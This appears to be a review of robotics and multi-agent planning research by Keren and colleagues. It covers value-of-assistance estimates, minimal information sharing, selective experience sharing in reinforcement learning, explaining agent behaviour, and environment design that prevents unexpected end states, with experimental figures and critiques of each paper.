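Unlike grasping, which takes one decision, many tasks take a long series of them. *Estimating Value of Assistance for Online POMDP Robotic Agents* (Goshen and Keren, 2025) gives the example of a robot arm that has to put two cups on a table and pour soda into them. One large block hides the soda can and another makes the blue cup hard to reach. The arm can't move either block, but a second robot with a suction gripper can if it pauses its own work.

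They model the arm's task as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which specifies the possible states of the world, the available actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and the reward for each action. The robot can't see the state directly, so the POMDP also specifies the observations it can receive and their probabilities. *Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning* (2026) explains that the robot's belief about the current state sums up everything relevant in its past actions and observations, so the robot can plan from that belief alone.

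Many robots plan as they go, because finding the best plan for a large POMDP exactly would take too long. Such a robot considers some possible futures from its current belief, takes one action, observes the result and plans again. This makes VOA slow to calculate, because the helper has to simulate a teammate that replans at every step. If each decision takes half a second, a task has 30 decisions and the helper simulates it 200 times, evaluating one act of help takes 50 minutes, and the teammate may have finished by then.

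Goshen and Keren tested three quicker estimates. First-Action Value runs the teammate's planner once with help and once without, and compares the resulting estimates of future reward. Rollout-Policy assumes the teammate follows the simple rule its planner uses for quick guesses about the distant future. Full Information assumes the teammate sees everything and its actions always have predictable results, so the helper can use ordinary planning methods to find the best plan with and without help.

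They used two tests, a modified version of RockSample and a manipulation task with robot arms. RockSample is a standard problem described in *Heuristic Search Value Iteration for POMDPs* (2012). A rover explores a grid containing good and bad rocks, with an unreliable sensor for telling them apart from a distance. It gains 10 points for sampling a good rock and loses 10 for a bad one.

Full Information gave the best balance of speed and accuracy across the two. It took under 0.1 seconds, its estimates correlated strongly with the measured VOA, and it consistently identified helpful actions. First-Action Value was also promising, but Rollout-Policy did not capture the long-term effects of help.

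### When the estimate can mislead

The success of Full Information is surprising because it ignores the teammate's lack of information. Suppose a rover with a broken sensor is next to a rock that is equally likely to be good or bad. Sampling it is worth 0 on average. If a helper reveals the rock's type, the rover samples it only when it is good, which is worth 5 on average, so the true VOA is 5. Full Information assumes that the rover already knows the type, so it gives a value of 5 with or without help, and a VOA of 0.

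As *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) notes, assuming full observability never underestimates what a robot can achieve. Optimistic estimates are safe in Keren's searches for better environments because they keep the program from discarding a good design. But VOA is the difference between two values, and subtracting one optimistic estimate from another can give a result that is too high or too low. The errors may largely cancel when help makes a cup easier to reach, but they don't when the benefit of help is information.

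Moving the block that hides the soda can seems to be help of that kind. Full Information might still give it a positive value if the block is also in the arm's way. If the main benefit is a better view, First-Action Value looks safer because it accounts for the teammate's uncertainty. A fast estimate that includes the value of information may also be possible. *Heuristics for Partially Observable Stochastic Contingent Planning* (Shani, 2024) presents one that simplifies the planning problem, but it is designed to guide a robot's own planning, not to choose whom to help.

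Every version of VOA also depends on what the helper knows about its teammate. A helper that is unsure of the teammate's goal has to infer it or average VOA over the possible goals. The two robots may also hold different beliefs. If the arm wrongly believes the mug is upright, a helper that knows better should tell it. But if the helper assumes the arm shares its belief, it will conclude that the message is worthless. Masarwy and colleagues' general formula allows for separate beliefs, but their experiments give both robots the same initial belief.

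VOA is also limited to evaluating one act of help at a time. If two blocks both hide the can, moving either one alone achieves nothing, although moving both might be well worth the effort. Bloch and Salzman, also at the Technion, point out in *Offline Task Assistance Planning on a Graph* (2024) that the VOA work on navigation and grasping covers help at only one point on a robot's path. They plan a whole route for a helper that follows a moving teammate, for example to keep a camera on a cup of water. Sometimes the helper should skip an early chance to help so that it can help for longer later. They prove that finding the best route is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in every case, but their algorithm solved complex examples in simulation and worked on real robots.

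A robot can also use experience to learn when help is worthwhile. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), a robot exploring difficult terrain learns to predict how well it will do alone and with human help, and uses the predictions to decide when to ask. The robot doesn't need a hand-built model of how useful help will be, but it does need experience of being helped. VOA can be calculated for a team that has never worked together, as long as the helper already has a good model of its teammate.

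## Sharing information among agents and explaining their behaviour

The value of assistance is an average, so a high value may not be enough for a robot that must not fail. Suppose a robot has to deliver a parcel to a storeroom with two doors. It knows that exactly one is open, but not which, and it may get stuck if it tries the locked one. A cautious robot will wait in the corridor, even though another robot that has just passed the doors could tell it which one is open in a single message.

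### The least a robot needs to know

In *Helpful Information Sharing for Partially Informed Planning Agents*, Keren, Wies and Bernardini (2023) look for the smallest set of facts that, when shared with a partially informed robot, guarantees it can reach its goal. They have in mind teams of underwater robots, which can exchange very little data while submerged and use up resources each time they surface to communicate.

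At the storeroom, the helper needs to tell the robot only that the left door is open. Saying that the right door is locked would work equally well, because the robot can infer the rest. If the robot can safely sense from the corridor whether a door is open, the helper should send nothing.

The helper could test every possible set of facts, starting with the smallest, but this soon takes too long. Keren and colleagues instead turn the question into a single planning problem about what the robot knows. The fact "the left door is open" becomes two facts, "the robot knows the left door is open" and "the robot knows the left door is not open". Neither is true at the start. To go through the door, the robot must know that it is open.

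A plan in the translated problem can include ordinary actions, inferences, and messages from the helper. It can also rely on facts that the robot will be able to sense along the way, provided the helper knows they are true. The planner looks for the plan with the lowest artificial score. Each message adds more to the score than all the other steps together, so the chosen plan has the fewest messages. For example, if a message adds 100 and a step adds 1, a route of 20 steps with one message scores 120 and a route of 5 steps with two messages scores 205, so the planner picks the longer route.

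The paper's condition for how high the cost must be counts each available action only once. Because a plan may repeat an action many times, a message's cost could meet the condition and still be too low to guarantee the smallest set. Setting the cost above that of any plan worth considering would fix this.

Keren and colleagues tested the method on at least 100 problems in each of seven domains, with a limit of ten minutes per problem. The domains included Wumpus, a grid with hidden hazards, and an escape room in which the helper chooses which clues to give.

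| Domain | Solved by breadth-first search | Solved by the translation | Average facts needed for a safe plan | Average facts needed for a cheapest plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wumpus | 81% | 71% | 1.3 | 1.52 |
| Trail | 100% | 69% | 1 | 1 |
| Colour-balls | 0% | 77% | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| Colour-balls-EX | 0% | 45% | 2.09 | 2.09 |
| Unix | 56% | 99% | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| Logistics | 54% | 100% | 1.84 | 4.17 |
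| Escape room | 84% | 84% | 1.1 | 1.3 |

One or two facts were usually enough. In logistics, guaranteeing an optimal plan instead of any safe plan more than doubled the number of facts needed. On the logistics problems that every method solved, the translation took 0.3 seconds, compared with 37 for breadth-first search. It did worse on Wumpus and Trail because problems with very many possible messages exhausted its memory.

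A helper that doesn't know enough to guarantee success can settle for a weaker guarantee, in which the robot relies on a few unverified assumptions. Allowing three assumptions instead of one cut the average number of facts from 2.79 to 1.5 in the escape room, but made no difference in four of the other domains.

Like the value of assistance, the guarantee depends on how accurately the helper models the robot. If the helper wrongly believes the robot knows that exactly one door is open, it might send "the right door is locked", and the robot would still be stuck in the corridor. The method also assumes that messages always arrive and sensors never err. Keren and colleagues leave unreliable messages and sensors to future work.

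### Passing on surprising experiences

Unlike the storeroom robot, which has a model of its task and lacks only a few facts, agents that use reinforcement learning start without a model. When several of them learn side by side, they may repeat each other's mistakes. In *Selectively Sharing Experiences Improves Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Gerstgrasser, Danino and Keren (2023) let each agent share a few of its experiences with the others during training.

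An experience records the state the agent was in, what it did, the reward it received and the state that followed. Each agent stores experiences in a memory and repeatedly learns from samples of them. It also keeps an estimate Q(S, A) of the total future reward from taking action A in state S. The temporal-difference error measures how far an experience departs from that estimate:

error = |R + γ · max Q(S′, a′) − Q(S, A)|

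Here R is the reward received, S′ is the next state, γ is the discount factor, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in S′. Suppose an agent expected a total of 2, but receives 5 and now expects another 4 from the next state. If γ is 0.9, the error is 5 + 3.6 − 2 = 6.6.

In the main version of the method, an agent compares each new error with those of its last 1,500 experiences. If the error is in, say, the top 10 per cent, the agent sends the experience to all the others, which add it to their own memories. Each agent then learns as usual from its own memory. The agents need only a channel for these messages, not a central program to train them.

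The clearest results come from Pursuit, a game in which eight agents chase 30 randomly moving targets around a 16-by-16 grid. At least two agents must surround a target to capture it. After 800,000 steps, agents that shared experiences selectively earned a total reward of 454.5 per game, compared with 181.4 for agents that shared none. Sharing every experience or a small random selection gave no significant improvement over sharing none, and with longer training, sharing everything did slightly worse. The best results came from sharing between 1 and 10 per cent of experiences.

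When eight agents each share 10 per cent of their experiences with the rest of the group, an agent receives about seven experiences from the others for every ten of its own, so roughly 40 per cent of its new memories come from them. With full sharing the figure is 87.5 per cent. Most of those shared experiences are probably routine, which may be why full sharing didn't help.

Souza, Ramos and Ralha (2019), in *Experience Sharing Between Cooperative Reinforcement Learning Agents*, had already found that two agents gained nothing from sharing random experiences. Their best method for selecting which experiences to share roughly halved the number of rounds needed to learn the task. Gerstgrasser and colleagues extended the evidence for selective sharing to larger groups and a wider range of games.

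Selective sharing beat no sharing in all seven games they tried, including a team battle and a two-player version of *Space Invaders*. They also compared it with parameter sharing, in which a central program trains one set of network weights for all the agents. Selective sharing did better in Pursuit, about the same in the battle game, and worse in a game where the agents flee from predators. Each result came from only a few training runs, and the paper gives the number as three in one place and five in another.

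The main limitation is that the agents must be interchangeable, with the same possible actions and the same kind of observations. The rule uses the sender's surprise to estimate how much the receiver would learn. This is reasonable for eight identical pursuers, but an experience that is surprising for a drone, such as a gust of wind, may be useless to a wheeled robot. Gerstgrasser and colleagues suggest using the receiver's error instead, but this would require more central control or a way for the sender to predict that error.

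Other researchers have since tried the idea in wireless networks. According to *Selective Experience Sharing In Reinforcement Learning Enhances Interference Management*, agents that shared 75 per cent fewer experiences still achieved 98 per cent of the spectral efficiency (the amount of data carried per unit of radio spectrum) of agents that shared them all. Full sharing was slightly better here, so its poor result in Pursuit may not hold everywhere.

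### Explaining behaviour that surprises an observer

A trained agent may behave well and still puzzle the person watching it. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Model Transforms* (Finkelstein, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a taxi that drives away from its waiting passenger. The observer doesn't know that the taxi is low on fuel and heading for a petrol station.

Their program looks for a change to the model of the task that would make the agent behave as the observer expected. It might first retrain the taxi with the ability to drive through walls. If the taxi still goes the wrong way, walls are probably not what the observer overlooked. The program then lets the taxi drive without fuel, and the taxi goes straight to the passenger, which suggests an explanation: "It would have done what you expected if it didn't need fuel."

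A change to the model can serve as an explanation because it isolates a difference between the real task and the task the observer had in mind. But the change has to mean something to the observer. Relabelling "left" as "right", for example, could make any behaviour match the observer's expectations but would explain nothing. Finkelstein and colleagues therefore give their program a list of meaningful changes, such as dropping a requirement for an action or ignoring an unlikely outcome, and prefer the explanation with the fewest changes.

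The search borrows from Keren's work on redesigning environments, but it alters models of the environment rather than the real setting. It tries small sets of changes before larger ones, and is slow because the agent has to learn the task again in each altered model. Starting from what the agent has already learned can save time, as can testing changes in groups. If removing every wall makes no difference, the program doesn't try removing them one at a time.

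Grouping can miss the right explanation. Suppose the observer overlooked one wall but knows about the rest. If the program removes all the walls at once, the taxi might take a new shortcut that matches the expected route no better than before. The program would then skip the single wall that explains why the routes differ.

Finkelstein and colleagues tested the method in 12 simulated environments, including the taxi, a slippery frozen lake and puzzles with blocks, and allowed at most three changes per explanation. The full search produced the best matches, but in one environment it took more than seven times as long as the version with both shortcuts. That version still scored at least 84 per cent in every single-agent environment. The score is hard to interpret because the text defines it as the share of states in which the agent did what the observer expected, while a caption describes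 it as the share of problems with a satisfactory match.

Finkelstein and colleagues did not test the explanations on people. The observers were programs that planned with some features of the task missing, so the experiments show that the search can reproduce an expected behaviour, but not that its result would help anyone understand the agent. For example, a person might know that taxis need fuel but have assumed that the tank was full. Removing the fuel requirement would produce the route they expected, but "taxis need fuel" would tell them nothing new. Finkelstein and colleagues left studies with people and putting the changes into ordinary language to future work.

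More recent work by others has tested robots' explanations with people. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), participants taught a robot to move a mug. In some trials, they first heard which part of the task the robot didn't understand. Unlike the taxi's explanation, which would correct the person, this one helps the person correct the robot.

### Preventing unexpected end states

Explaining a robot's behaviour afterwards is little help if the behaviour has already caused harm. In *Reducing Human-Robot Goal State Divergence with Environment Design*, Sikes, Keren and Sreedharan (2024) describe a person who asks a robot to water some greenhouse plants under heat lamps. The person expects it to use a watering can, but it uses a hose, splashes the hot lamps and starts a fire. The robot has carried out the request, but the person didn't think to mention the lamps because they didn't know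 it could use a hose.

Sikes and colleagues measure the gap by listing the facts that are true at the end:

goal state divergence = the facts true in only one of the two end states

If the person expected "plants watered, lamps intact" but the robot produced "plants watered, greenhouse on fire", the divergence contains two facts, the intact lamps and the fire.

A designer usually can't calculate this exactly, even with a good model of what the person believes, because the person might have any of several plans in mind. The method therefore calculates the largest and smallest divergence over every pair of plans, one that works according to the person's beliefs and one the robot could really carry out. In the greenhouse, the smallest is 0 because both plans might use the watering can, and the largest is 2 because the robot might use the hose. Taking the hose away lowers the largest to 0, which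 guarantees the expected result.

Putting the hose further away would make the robot less likely to use it, but wouldn't lower the maximum, because the robot could still fetch it. Sikes and colleagues acknowledge that counting such wasteful plans can lead to more drastic changes than necessary.

To find the largest divergence, planning software works out a plan for the person's version of the task, then one for the robot's, and compares the two end states fact by fact. Each agreement adds a very large penalty, so the solution with the lowest total penalty is the pair of plans whose end states disagree the most. Penalizing disagreements instead gives the smallest divergence. The approach resembles latest-split, which also combines two imagined agents in one planning problem.

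The redesign algorithm starts with single changes. It looks for one that lets at least one pair of plans end in the same state, then checks whether the largest divergence is within the designer's limit. If not, it rules that change out and looks for another. When no single changes are left, it tries pairs, then larger sets, so the first design it accepts uses as few changes as possible.

Sikes and colleagues ran the algorithm on 25 problems from each of five standard planning domains. They created the person's mistaken beliefs by deleting five facts from the starting state. In Blocksworld, where a robot stacks blocks, the algorithm took about 95 seconds on average, compared with 415 for a search through all possible designs. The algorithm saved the least time in logistics, taking 32 seconds compared with 49.

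These experiments measured speed on problems that the researchers built so that a perfect match was always possible. They knew five changes would be enough, because restoring the five deleted facts to the person's model would remove the mismatch. Restoring a fact is more like telling the person something than moving a hose. No people took part, so it remains untested whether a redesign based on a model of someone's beliefs would spare a real person an unpleasant surprise.

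After the 2024 preprint, Sikes (2025) wrote a master's thesis on this work at Colorado State University, and Sikes, Keren and Sreedharan published a later version, *Reducing Goal State Divergence with Environment Design*, at the 2026 AAAI conference.

This project is the closest of Keren's to AI safety research. Sikes and colleagues compare it with work on value alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue what people want, and on avoiding harmful side effects. Some earlier methods rely on users to say which facts a robot must leave unchanged, or to rearrange the setting themselves. The new method does not, but it needs a model of the user's beliefs. The researchers suggest learning such models from data and reusing them across tasks and people with similar beliefs.

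Goal state divergence also gives all facts equal weight, so a wet floor counts as much as a fire. And a robot should not always do what a person expects. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) gives the example of someone who steps into the road without seeing an oncoming car. If a robot pulled them back, they would still be on the side where they started, and the measure would count that as a mismatch.
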